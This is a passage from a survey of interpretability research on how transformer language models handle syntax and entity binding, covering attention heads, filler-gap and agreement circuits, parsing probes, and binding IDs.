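Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, gave two reasons to doubt that attention weights explain a model's predictions. The weights often failed to correlate with other measures of a word's importance, such as how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input. They could also be replaced with very different weights while the prediction stayed nearly the same. If attention to *brilliant* explains why a network calls a review positive, moving that attention to an irrelevant word should change the prediction. Serrano and Smith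 (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, also altered the attention weights of trained classifiers and reached a milder conclusion, that attention is a noisy and fallible guide to importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding about correlations but objected to the experiment with replaced weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, bypassing the part of the network that computes the weights. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so many different weightings will produce the same number, but this does not show that any trained network would attend in those ways. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that attention hardly mattered on some of the tasks, and wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". A network forced to attend equally to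 every word classified news articles almost as well as the original (an F1 score of 0.960, against 0.964).

In what they considered a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete networks to make the same predictions with different attention weights. This worked, although the weights could not move as far from the originals as in the earlier experiment. They compared the two sets of weights by passing them to a simple model that looks at each word in isolation. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights therefore pick out informative words, but other weights can support the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can provide a plausible explanation of a decision, but that researchers looking for the one faithful explanation should be wary of it.

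The results do not transfer directly to syntactic heads, because Wiegreffe and Pinter studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer near the output, whereas BERT's heads feed one another across 12 layers. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that the dispute rested largely on classifiers and extends the question to models that predict the next token. Clark and colleagues replied to Jain and Wallace that they had a different aim, which was to find out what a model has learned. For that purpose, they argued, a head that has learned a syntactic relation is interesting even if the model does not always use it.

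That defence is fair, but it gives up the claim that matters most for a symbolic reading, that the grammatical relations heads follow play a causal role in the model's processing. Machine translation offers some evidence for such a role. Clark and colleagues cite work by Voita and colleagues, who removed many heads from translation models without much harm. The heads that remained important tended to have a recognisable function, such as tracking syntax. Patching experiments on grammar, which *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) includes in its review, test causal use more precisely.

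### A sudden change during training

Removing a head from a trained model doesn't show whether the model could have learned the same ability another way. The model may fail only because the rest of the network came to depend on a pattern that formed early in training. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) therefore intervened while the model was still learning.

They use the term "syntactic attention structure" for heads specialising in grammatical relations. To measure it, they chose the best head for each relation and counted how many words in a treebank it linked to the right parent. They measured grammatical ability separately with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. One sentence in each pair is acceptable, such as *these patients do respect themselves*, and the other is not, such as *these patients do respect himself*. The model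 is correct if it scores the acceptable sentence higher, so guessing yields 50%.

Chen and colleagues trained BERT three times from different random starting points. Each time, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Syntactic attention structure rose sharply at the start of this drop and then levelled off. Accuracy on the grammar benchmark BLiMP rose abruptly soon afterwards. This order suggests that the attention pattern makes the grammatical ability possible, but both could also result from a third change.

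To test this, they added a term to the loss:

L = L_MLM + λ Σ γ(i, j)

L_MLM is the ordinary loss for filling in hidden words. The sum runs over all pairs of words that stand in a dependency relation, which an automatic parser had identified in the training text. For each pair, γ is the largest attention weight that any head puts on the link, added up over both directions. A positive λ penalises attention between grammatically related words, and a negative λ rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three runs were as follows, where GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks:

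| Training | Loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 69% |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 59% |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 74% |

Suppression throughout training removed the sudden rise in grammatical accuracy and left the model worse on all three measures. Promotion did not improve grammatical accuracy either, and it raised the loss more than suppression did.

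The effect of suppression depended on when it ended. With the penalty in place, the loss dropped suddenly at a different point, about 6,000 steps, which Chen and colleagues attribute to an alternative strategy that competes with syntactic attention. When they lifted the penalty well before that drop, syntactic attention appeared sooner and more strongly than usual, and the model performed slightly better than usual, though longer training erased the advantage. Lifting it during the drop produced the worst models by every measure. When they lifted it after the drop, syntactic attention never jumped, but the harm to the model was limited.

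Syntactic attention structure seems to help a model acquire grammar at a certain stage, but Chen and colleagues go further than their results support when they conclude that it is necessary for grammatical ability. A model without the structure still scored 67% on BLiMP, well above chance and seven points below normal. The penalty used to suppress the structure also discourages strong attention between related words for any purpose, and a verb's subject and object help predict the verb for reasons other than grammar. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the real cause may be a closely related pattern. Among 25 finished BERT models that differed only in their random seed, those with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar, so the structure's final strength doesn't seem to determine how good the grammar becomes.

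### Models that predict the next token

Unlike BERT, current language models cannot attend to later words, so *the* cannot attend to *bird*. Researchers can still apply the scoring method if they count a link in either direction, as *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) does for GPT-2-type models.

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, used the same approach on small GPT-2 models and on Pythia, a family of models with many saved training checkpoints. Syntactic attention structure rose suddenly in these models too, and BLiMP scores then improved. Two-layer GPT-2 models trained with Chen and colleagues' penalty had lower BLiMP scores, so the penalty's effect on grammar is not limited to BERT.

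The study was mainly about how people read. Readers slow down at unexpected words, and a language model's probabilities predict these delays. The predictions of reading times improve early in training but often get worse later, even as the model gets better at predicting text. In three of four collections of reading times, the turning point came when syntactic and induction heads appeared, at about 64 million training tokens in the small models and 2 billion in Pythia.

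Aoyama and Wilcox then switched off individual heads to test whether the syntactic ones caused the decline. The results were inconclusive. Correlations had opposite signs in the two model families, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training lessened the decline, which suggests that the heads matter through their effect on later learning. This result is also a reason not to treat syntactic heads as evidence that a model processes sentences as people do.

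*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tracked attention from the word that decides whether a sentence is grammatical to the earlier word it depends on. Around the time the model began to generalise, this attention changed most in a small number of heads, and the strongest heads differed between grammatical phenomena.

The heads that handle a grammatical relation can also change during training. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tracked subject–verb agreement, as in *the bird builds* and *the birds build*, through the training of Pythia models. The models learned agreement early, at first with a diffuse set of neurons, and the circuit kept changing after the behaviour had become stable. In the one-billion-parameter model, two heads controlled agreement early in training, and a different head controlled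 it later, when the circuit had shrunk to a few components.

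## Do models use grammatical structure, and do they compute a parse?

Patching and related interventions can show whether a model uses grammatical information when it predicts a word. Most of these experiments look for the information a model uses to choose between a grammatical and an ungrammatical next word. A parse covers the structure of the whole sentence, and a model might choose the right word without building one.

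### Fillers and gaps

In *the man knows who the teacher liked*, *liked* has no object after it because *who* is already its object. Linguists call *who* the filler and the empty place after *liked* the gap. (In filler-role pairs, "filler" has a broader meaning and refers to any element of a structure.) If *that* replaces *who*, *liked* needs an object after it, such as *her*.

The same relation occurs in constructions that look quite different. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, studied seven of them, using pairs of prompts of the following kinds, with and without a filler:

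| Construction | Prompt with / without filler | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| Question after *know* | The man knows *who* / *that* the teacher liked | . / her |
| Question after *wonder* | The boy wondered *who* / *if* the doctor admired | . / him |
| Direct question | Then, *who* did / did the girl choose | ? / them |
| Relative clause | The girl *who* / *and* the teacher admired | was / him |
| Cleft | It was *the man* / *clear* that the boss scared | . / him |
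| Pseudo-cleft | *Who* / *That* the dancer is listening to | is / you |
| Topicalisation | Actually, *the kid* the guest / the guest hated | . / them |

They generated the prompts from templates and a vocabulary of 4,275 words, and varied both the fillers and the next words so that a mechanism tied to *who* alone would not look general. Then they patched one component at a time and measured how far the prediction moved. For filler-gap pairs, their measure amounts to

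score = log [ p(.) / p(her) × p\*(her) / p\*(.) ]

where p is a probability in the *who* sentence and p\* is the same probability after a patch from the *that* sentence. Suppose the full stop is 15 times as likely as *her* before the patch, and *her* is twice as likely as the full stop afterwards. The score is then log 30, or about 3.4. A patch that changes nothing scores zero.

In Pythia 1B, a model with 16 layers, the scores suggest the following sequence for *the man knows who the teacher liked*:

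1. In the early layers, the MLPs at *who* add information that distinguishes it from *that*. Kumon and Yanaka interpret this as the word's syntactic role.
2. In the middle layers, a few attention heads carry this information to *liked*. The most important are heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2, where the first number is the layer, counted from zero. The score for the residual stream at *liked* rises sharply around layer 7.
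3. In the later layers, the MLPs at *liked* use the information to favour the full stop over *her*.

The same heads stood out in all seven constructions and in 20 natural sentences with embedded questions. They did not stand out in a control task in which the model had to name the country for a capital city mentioned about as many words earlier. In larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models, a few heads also stood out across the constructions.

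This is good evidence for word-independence, because the heads perform the same function for *who*, *the man* and *the kid*. It is weaker evidence for binding. The model must represent at *liked* that the verb already has an object, but the choice between a full stop and *her* does not test whether it also represents who was liked.

The shared mechanism also developed at different speeds for different constructions. Questions after *know* or *wonder* are about 15 times as frequent as pseudo-clefts in a sample of English web text. The residual-stream scores for the questions had almost reached their final level by training step 4,000, while those for pseudo-clefts were still below theirs at step 10,000. A single symbolic rule for gaps would cover both constructions as soon as the model learned it, but the rarer construction came to rely on the shared heads only gradually.

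### No common mechanism for *any* and *ever*

Words such as *any* and *ever* are negative polarity items, which are acceptable only in certain contexts. *No student has liked any* can begin a sentence, but *the student has liked any* cannot. Negation is one such context. Kumon and Yanaka tested eight, including conditionals (*if the guest eats any*), questions, superlatives and *only*. They had to adapt the measure because the alternative word *some* is acceptable with or without a licensing word such as *no*, so they left *some* out and compared the probability of *any* or *ever* between the two prompts.

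This time the important components differed between contexts. With *no*, some of the relevant attention occurred in earlier layers than in other contexts, and conditionals and superlatives depended on different heads and MLPs. Some linguists have proposed that all licensing contexts share one logical property, and an earlier study had found signs of such a uniform mechanism in a recurrent network. Kumon and Yanaka found none in Pythia, and suggest that the contexts differ too much in the meaning that the model must combine with syntax. So although patching found shared components across filler-gap sentences, it does not find them for every group of constructions that linguists give a single label.

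### Amplifying the heads

Kumon and Yanaka tested whether heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 matter beyond the prompts used to identify them. They multiplied the heads' activations by a factor between 0.8 and 1.5 and measured accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark of paired acceptable and unacceptable sentences. Factors above 1 improved accuracy on filler-gap sentences, or left it unchanged where it was already near the maximum. Accuracy also improved for gaps in subject position and after prepositions, although the original prompts contained only object gaps.

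Performance also improved on other kinds of sentence, including those with negative polarity items. Subject–verb agreement improved only where a phrase separated the subject from the verb. Kumon and Yanaka therefore suspect that the heads serve long-distance dependencies more generally, so "filler-gap heads" would be too narrow a name. In Gemma 3 1B, amplifying the corresponding heads by 1.5 raised accuracy on HANS, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 52.3% to 54.9%. That gain is small, and guessing yields 50%. The experiments never scaled the heads by less than 0.8, so they don't show how well a model would do without them.

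### Moving a filler from one construction to another

Even if two constructions use the same heads, the heads could carry different information in each. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested this by transferring information between constructions. They used distributed alignment search, a method that learns a direction *a* in the residual stream and replaces only the part of a vector that lies along it:

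b_new = b + (s · a − b · a) a

Here b is the vector in the sentence under study, s is the vector in the sentence that supplies the change, and *a* has length one. The parts of b in other directions stay the same.

Boguraev and colleagues learned the direction from some constructions and tested it on another. If the constructions share a representation, a direction learned from questions should also work in a cleft, making the model continue *it was clear that the man liked* with a full stop, as though the sentence contained a filler.

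In Pythia 1.4B, such transfers had a significantly greater effect at every position in single-clause sentences than transfers to two controls. One control was subject–verb agreement over a similar distance. The other used the same next words as the filler-gap sentences, but the choice between them depended on whether the verb takes an object. The shared direction is therefore not just a preference for full stops over pronouns.

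However, the transfer was stronger when both sentences were about people, or both about things, even within a single construction. Grammatical theory does not explain this, since *who* and *what* leave the same kind of gap. Frequent constructions tended to transfer well to rarer ones. Relative clauses, the most frequent of the seven, did not, perhaps because they share fewer features with the others. A direction learned from single-clause sentences lost much of its effect when a second clause intervened, and regained it only near the final verb.

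Boguraev and colleagues leave open whether this is a noisy rule or whether the grammatical categories have fuzzy boundaries, as they may in people. A technical concern is that directions learned this way transfer poorly to sentences with new vocabulary, as Kumon and Yanaka found. Their patching results, which involve no training, independently support the shared mechanism.

### Agreement in English and Spanish

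The clearest example of an abstract grammatical variable comes from subject–verb agreement. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) gave Gemma 2B prompts such as *the executive that embarrassed the manager*, which the model should continue with *has*, not *have*. Patching showed that information about whether the subject is singular or plural reaches the last position mainly through attention head 7 in layer 13. The head's output varies mostly along one direction, with singular subjects on one side and plural subjects on the other.

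An MLP neuron in the same layer takes this signal as input. A positive activation raises the logits of plural forms such as *are* and *were*, while a negative one raises those of singular forms such as *is* and *has*.

Spanish prompts involved the same head and neuron. Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the direction they had found with English prompts and added it to the head's output on Spanish prompts with singular subjects. The model then predicted plural verbs. Subtracting the direction on prompts with plural subjects made it predict singular verbs. The most likely words other than verbs hardly changed. The experimenters had therefore changed the subject's number with little effect on the rest of the prediction, and a symbolic description requires this separability.

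The head would have scored poorly in a study of attention patterns that match dependencies, because it attends broadly across the prompt. A less influential head, four layers later, concentrates on the subject noun. By the middle layers, *that* and *embarrassed* may already contain information from the subject, so the earlier head can get it without attending to the noun itself.

Two other Gemma models contain a similar head, but in one of them the English direction fully reversed the Spanish prediction only when the subject was plural. Ferrando and Costa-jussà tested only Gemma models, and only in English and Spanish.

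Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, cites this circuit as evidence for "near-discrete" processing, by which she means that a small part of the network has an interpretable causal role in handling one piece of linguistic information. The agreement circuit fits that definition well, but it carries only the subject's number, which alone does not identify which word is the subject.

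Related work has found shared grammatical features in many more languages. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. In Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, many directions for number, gender and tense served several languages at once. Removing only these multilingual directions reduced the accuracy of classifiers for the grammatical properties almost to chance. The paper concerns properties such as "plural" and "past", and neither it nor Brinkmann and colleagues' 2024 tree-search study identifies attention heads that parse sentences.

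### What a parser has to compute

A parser has to work out how all the words of a sentence fit together. Dependency trees link individual words, but much of the work on parsing in transformers uses trees of phrases instead. The following small grammar builds verb phrases (VP) from verbs (V), noun phrases (NP) and prepositional phrases (PP), which start with a preposition (P). The number after each rule is its probability:

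- VP → V NP (0.7); VP → VP PP (0.3)
- NP → NP PP (0.2); NP → *cats* (0.4); NP → *bells* (0.4)
- PP → P NP (1); V → *chase* (1); P → *with* (1)

This is a probabilistic context-free grammar. "Context-free" means that a rule can apply to a symbol regardless of the symbols around it. The grammar gives *chase cats with bells* two parses, one in which the cats have bells and one in which somebody uses bells to chase them.

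The number of possible trees grows very quickly with the length of a sentence, so parsers avoid building them one by one. They use dynamic programming, which solves each small problem once, stores the answer and reuses it in larger ones. Here the stored answer is the inside probability, the probability that a category A produces exactly the words from i to j:

α(A, i, j) = Σ P(A → B C) × α(B, i, k) × α(C, k+1, j)

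The sum runs over all rules for A and all places k at which the words can split in two. Starting with single words, the algorithm fills in a table:

| Words | Category | Inside probability |
|---|---|---|
| cats | NP | 0.4 |
| bells | NP | 0.4 |
| chase cats | VP | 0.7 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.28 |
| with bells | PP | 1 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 |
| cats with bells | NP | 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.032 |
| chase cats with bells | VP | 0.7 × 1 × 0.032 + 0.3 × 0.28 × 0.4 = 0.056 |

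Both parses use the stored value for *with bells*. In the last row, the parse in which the cats have bells contributes 0.0224, or 40% of the total, and the other contributes 60%.

A second pass, from the whole phrase down to the words, computes outside probabilities, which measure how well a phrase fits its surroundings. The outside probability of *cats with bells* as a noun phrase is 0.7. Multiplying this by the inside probability of 0.032 again gives 0.0224, so these three words have a 40% chance of forming a phrase. The two passes together make up the inside–outside algorithm.

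### What a transformer can be built to do

Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) proved in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* that a transformer with suitable weights can run this algorithm. In their construction, the vector at each word stores the inside probabilities of all phrases that start or end there. The first layer computes these probabilities for two-word phrases, the next layer for three-word phrases, and so on. For *cats with bells*, a head at *cats* attends to *bells* and combines the probabilities of phrases that start at *cats* with those of phrases that end at *bells*, weighted by the probabilities of the grammar rules. After the longest phrase, a similar series of layers computes the outside probabilities.

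The exact construction is far larger than BERT. A grammar derived from an English treebank has about 1,600 categories, and an average sentence has about 25 words. For these sizes, the construction needs roughly 1,600 heads per layer, 50 layers and vectors of length 80,000, compared with 12 heads per layer, 12 layers and vectors of length 768 in BERT.

Zhao and colleagues then reduced the size by keeping only the most frequent categories and compressing their probabilities. Fifteen heads per layer were enough for an F1 score of 71% on the phrases in the treebank, compared with 79% for the full algorithm and under 40% for a simple baseline. For a 25-word sentence, the vectors would be 1,275 numbers long. But the reduced version still needs about two layers per word, which makes it much deeper than BERT.

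They also proved that on text generated by such a grammar, the inside–outside algorithm achieves the lowest possible loss for filling in hidden words. Training therefore rewards a model for matching the algorithm's predictions, but the model could compute them in a different way.

### What researchers found in trained models

Zhao and colleagues trained RoBERTa-type models on artificial text from the English grammar to see what training produces. The text followed English syntax but made no sense, so a probe could not use word meaning to guess the parse. A linear probe recovered trees with an F1 score of 71%, compared with 82% for the inside–outside algorithm on the same text. Probes scored below 41% on the embeddings alone, before any layer had combined the words.

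Probes could also estimate the probability that a stretch of words forms a phrase. On real English sentences, a small neural probe's estimates correlated with the algorithm's values at 0.93 for two-word stretches and 0.77 for ten-word stretches. A linear probe's estimates correlated at 0.88 for two-word stretches but only 0.51 for ten-word stretches.

These models contain information that the algorithm would compute, but they probably do not compute it the way the construction does. The exact construction needs 49 layers for a 25-word sentence, yet a three-layer model scored 70% on recovering trees, almost the same as the twelve-layer model. The three-layer model therefore cannot be working through phrases one length at a time. Zhao and colleagues also did not intervene on the models, so their probes do not show that the predictions depend on the tree.

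In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied next-token predictors trained on much harder grammars. Their main grammars produce strings of hundreds of symbols, each a 1, 2 or 3, and it is hard to infer a string's structure from a short stretch of it. The models were the size of the smallest GPT-2. After training, they could usually continue a string grammatically, and their output was too varied to be explained by simple memorisation.

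The models' final vectors also encoded the tree. On the hardest grammar, a linear probe identified the phrases containing each symbol with 93% to 100% accuracy, depending on the level of the tree. The same probe scored 45% to 71% on an untrained network. The category of a phrase was readable at or next to its last symbol, which is the earliest point where a left-to-right model has all the information it needs to determine the category.

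The attention patterns were consistent with this arrangement. Heads often attend to nearby symbols regardless of grammatical structure, so Allen-Zhu and Li first subtracted the average attention for each distance. The remaining attention tended to go from the end of one phrase to the end of the phrase just before it. A left-to-right parser needs this link. In the small grammar, once *bells* completes the phrase *with bells*, the parser has to look back to *cats*, where both the noun phrase *cats* and the verb phrase *chase cats* end.

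Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the models use something like dynamic programming. They don't claim to have found a particular algorithm, because the same dynamic programming table can be filled in exponentially many orders.

One of their own comparisons weakens the evidence from attention. They also trained a model whose heads always average over a fixed number of preceding symbols, regardless of what those symbols are. These heads cannot selectively attend to the ends of phrases, yet the probe recovered the tree from this model just as accurately. The tree can therefore become readable without the attention pattern that is supposed to build it. Flexible attention does help, since the models with ordinary attention and relative positions generated correct strings more reliably on the hardest grammars.

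*Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* cites both studies as showing that transformers "approximately implement the inside algorithm".

That wording overstates the evidence, since neither study identified the steps of the computation or tested whether predictions depend on them. The 2026 paper notes that both studies leave open how a model would learn such an algorithm and how much data it would need.

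### Readable trees and grammatical performance

If models rely on the trees that probes recover, models whose trees are easier to recover should be better at grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian et al., 2025) tested this prediction on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Its main probe learns to place words so that the distance between any two matches the number of edges between them in the dependency tree. The study compared how many edges the probe recovered from each model with that model's accuracy on the grammar benchmark BLiMP.

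Differences in the probe's score accounted for about 5% of the differences in accuracy, and this weak relation was not statistically significant. Two other syntactic probes predicted accuracy no better. The relation was significant for only one of 13 grammatical phenomena, the agreement of words such as *themselves* with what they refer to. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even that result, because a control probe trained only on word similarity predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, which should have been unrelated to it.

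Whole trees may be too coarse a measure, so the study also looked at the one edge that should matter most, such as the link between subject and verb in a sentence that tests agreement. On three of four difficult test sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong in only 40% to 60% of cases for most models. Whether the probe found the right edge was therefore a poor predictor of whether the model would prefer the right sentence.

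This does not show that models ignore syntax. Agarwal and colleagues made no interventions, and a model might use structure in a form that these probes miss, or need much less than a tree. The agreement circuit in Gemma, for example, needs only the subject's number (singular or plural) at the position before the verb, which a probe for dependency edges does not measure. The result does show that decoding a tree from a model is no substitute for testing what the model can do or how it does it.

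### How broad the evidence is

*The Grammar of Transformers* surveys the field up to July 2025, covering 337 articles. Of these, 140 examine internal mechanisms, and 79% of those 140 report clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. That figure reflects the original researchers' own judgments, and studies with positive results are more likely to be published.

The review also classifies 81% of the methods as purely observational, so most of the evidence cannot establish that a model uses the grammatical structure being studied. Probing succeeded about equally often for all kinds of grammatical phenomena, although the models' performance on them varied considerably, a mismatch that fits the findings of Agarwal and colleagues.

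The evidence is also narrow. English is the only language studied in 69% of the articles, and BERT accounts for 30% of the results, or 58% with its variants. The reviewers wanted to compare mechanisms across studies, but when they sorted the studies by method and phenomenon, the groups were too small and varied to combine.

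## How does a model link an entity to what is said of it?

Grammar alone does not determine which things in a text belong together. Take the text *The apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1. Box 1 contains the*. The two halves of the first sentence have the same structure, and the next word should be *peach* only because this text pairs the peach with Box 1. A model cannot have learned that pairing in training. It has to bind the object to the box while processing the text, then recover the pair to complete the second sentence. Researchers have studied this ability mostly with interventions, so the causal evidence is better than for parsing.

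### The indirect-object circuit

An influential early circuit study, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), examined a simpler problem. It gave GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, unfinished sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The next word should be *Mary*, the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other 99.3% of the time. This measure is lenient, since the right name's probability averaged only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task as a test case, reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the model.

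Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces only what one component passes to another. They found three main steps:

1. Duplicate detection. At the second *John*, duplicate-token heads attend to the first *John* and record that the name has occurred before, and where. Some induction heads do the same job by a different route.
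2. Inhibition. At the last word, *to*, other heads attend to the second *John* and pick up this record. They add it to the queries of the heads in step 3, which then attend less to both occurrences of *John*.
3. Name copying. Also at *to*, name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, *Mary*, and raise its logit.

The name movers will copy almost any name. Wang and colleagues calculated what these heads would output if they attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The circuit has 26 heads, including two that lower the logit of the name they attend to and several backup name movers. It reproduces most of the model's behaviour, but it failed the researchers' hardest test.

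The circuit's rule works for any pair of names but does not require binding. When one of the two names occurs twice, the model outputs the other. It does not have to represent that John is the giver or that anything belongs to Mary. This strategy fails on the box text because each object occurs only once, so the model has to represent which object goes with Box 1.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model gives an entity and its attribute the same abstract marker, called a binding ID. In their main task, the model is told that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. The model has to find Bob's country and recall its capital.

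In their account, the vector at each word is roughly a sum of content and marker. For an entity e and an attribute a in pair number k,

vector at e = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

vector at a = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f is the content and b is the binding vector. In the box text, the vectors at *apple* and *0* contain binding vectors for pair 0, and those at *peach* and *1* contain binding vectors for pair 1. The two binding vectors for a pair need not be identical, as long as the model can match them. The model answers the question by finding the object whose binding vector matches that of Box 1.

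If this is right, exchanging the binding vectors should exchange the answers, even though every word stays in place. Feng and Steinhardt could not observe the binding vectors directly, but they could estimate the difference between two of them. They averaged the vectors at the first and second country over 500 texts, so that the effects of particular countries cancelled out, and subtracted one average from the other. Adding this difference to the vector at *France* and subtracting it from the vector at *Thailand* exchanges their markers. The table gives the accuracy of LLaMA-30B when the original text defines the right answer:

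| Binding vectors exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Those of the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Those of the people | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The scores count only the two cities, so a model choosing between them at random would be right about half the time. Scores near zero mean the model reliably named the other person's city. Exchanging both sets of markers restored the original pairs, and accuracy recovered as predicted. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

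The markers also work across tasks. Feng and Steinhardt removed the binding vectors from texts with three people and three countries, which reduced accuracy to chance (33%), and then inserted vectors estimated from other tasks. Vectors from a task about coloured shapes restored accuracy to 71%, and vectors from a task about favourite foods to 80%, compared with 88% for vectors from the original task. Vectors from texts that list all the people first and all the countries afterwards reached 87%, so the marker does not simply identify words that share a clause.

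Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in all sufficiently large models of the Pythia and LLaMA families, and the exchanges worked better as models grew. But binding IDs don't require a large model on simple tasks. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) found them in small networks trained from scratch on varied data.

A model can also store a pair without binding IDs. In one multiple-choice task, the text first assigns the letters A and C to the options *Positive* and *Negative*, then presents a film review to classify. A 13-billion-parameter model stored the letter itself at the end of the option. Feng and Steinhardt showed this by transferring the vectors at *ative*, the end of *Negative*, and at the space after it from a text with the two letters swapped. The transfer reversed almost all of the model's answers, even though both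 texts had the same tokens at those positions and would have had the same binding IDs.

### Four groups of heads

The exchange experiments show how a model stores a pair but not which components retrieve it. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for those components in Llama-7B, using texts with seven boxes. They also used path patching and found four groups of heads. In the two-box text, information passes from Group D to Group A:

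| Group | Where it is active | What it attends to | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (5 heads) | the first *1*, in *Box 1* | the words of its own clause, *the peach is in Box 1* | information about the clause |
| C (20 heads) | the second *1*, in the question | the first *1* | the position of the right object |
| B (7 heads) | the last word, *the* | the second *1* | the same position, to the queries of Group A |
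| A (40 heads) | the last word, *the* | *peach* | the word *peach*, to the output |

The total of 72 counts some heads more than once, because a head can belong to different groups at different words. Head 23 in layer 11 is in Groups B, C and D.

Group A takes the answer from *peach* itself, and the earlier groups only need to supply its position. To check this, Prakash and colleagues patched in heads from a second text with other objects and labels. Suppose the second text is *The map is in Box 4, the coat is in Box 7. Box 4 contains the*, where the answer is the first object, *map*. If a group carries the object's identity, patching it into the original run should produce *map*. If it carries a position, the model should output *apple*, the first object in the original text, even though *apple* isn't the right answer to either question.

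Patching Group A transferred the object, while patching Groups B and C mainly transferred its position. A similar test for the box label showed that they did not pass on the label. Group D did not respond clearly to any of these tests, so its description in the table is based on its attention pattern. Group D may also matter less, since removing it from the full model lowered accuracy only from 66% to 58%.

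With all other heads fixed at their average output, the circuit scored 66%, the same as the full model, while random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. But the circuit is incomplete. Removing Group A reduced the circuit's accuracy to zero but the full model's only to 19%, perhaps because backup heads took over.

Prakash and colleagues then examined three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, one of which they trained themselves. Training on conversations barely changed accuracy on the box task, but training on arithmetic raised it from 66% to 82%. The original 72-head circuit still scored 72% to 73% in the arithmetic models, so most of their ability came from the mechanism Llama-7B already had. The arithmetic models' own circuits were larger, with 175 heads, and included most of the original 72.

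To find out which step had improved, the researchers ran the original and arithmetic models on the same prompts and copied outputs from the arithmetic models into the original. Inserting Group A's outputs alone raised the original model's accuracy to that of the arithmetic model they came from. Group B's outputs also helped considerably. The larger circuit from one arithmetic model scored 77% in the original Llama-7B, compared with 66% for the full model. Llama-7B therefore already had heads that could do the task more accurately, and Prakash and colleagues suspect that other heads interfered with them.

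In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same four groups in CodeLlama-13B. Their study also covers objects that someone puts into a box, removes or moves.

### Order as the marker

"Position" could mean the number of tokens before *peach* or *peach*'s place as the second object. Prakash and colleagues compared these possibilities by changing the text that supplied the patch. Extra words at the start shifted every token but had little effect, and patching Group B still produced the predicted object 35% of the time. An extra object–box pair at the start reduced this to 25%, so Llama-7B seems to count pairs rather than tokens. Wording also matters. When the clause about the box in question said that the object was *not* in it, the figure fell to 18%, close to the chance level of 14%.

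Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a direction in Llama2-7B's vectors that encodes the order in which boxes are mentioned. They collected the vectors at the box labels and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, the labels lined up along one of these directions by order of mention, regardless of the letter on the box.

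Moving a label's vector along this direction changed the model's answer. In one text, Box Z came first and contained coffee, followed by boxes containing a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and meat. After one step, the model answered that Box Z contained the stone, after two steps the map, and after six the meat. But three steps gave the map again, and no number of steps gave the coat. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order occupies a range along the direction, so a step of fixed size can stay within one range or skip the next.

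This fits the binding-ID account and makes it more specific. If each text pairs one object with one box, "pair 1" and "second in order" are the same marker. The finding is also compatible with an experiment in which Feng and Steinhardt made the model treat the vectors of two entities as though they had exchanged places in the text, and the answers hardly changed. The model had already computed those vectors, so if each one already contained its order number, it would keep that number after the exchange.

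Order of mention may not fully explain the marker. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a subspace for bindings whose structure stays largely intact when the experimenters shuffle the text. Steering the model within that subspace still changes its output.

### Three ways to find the answer

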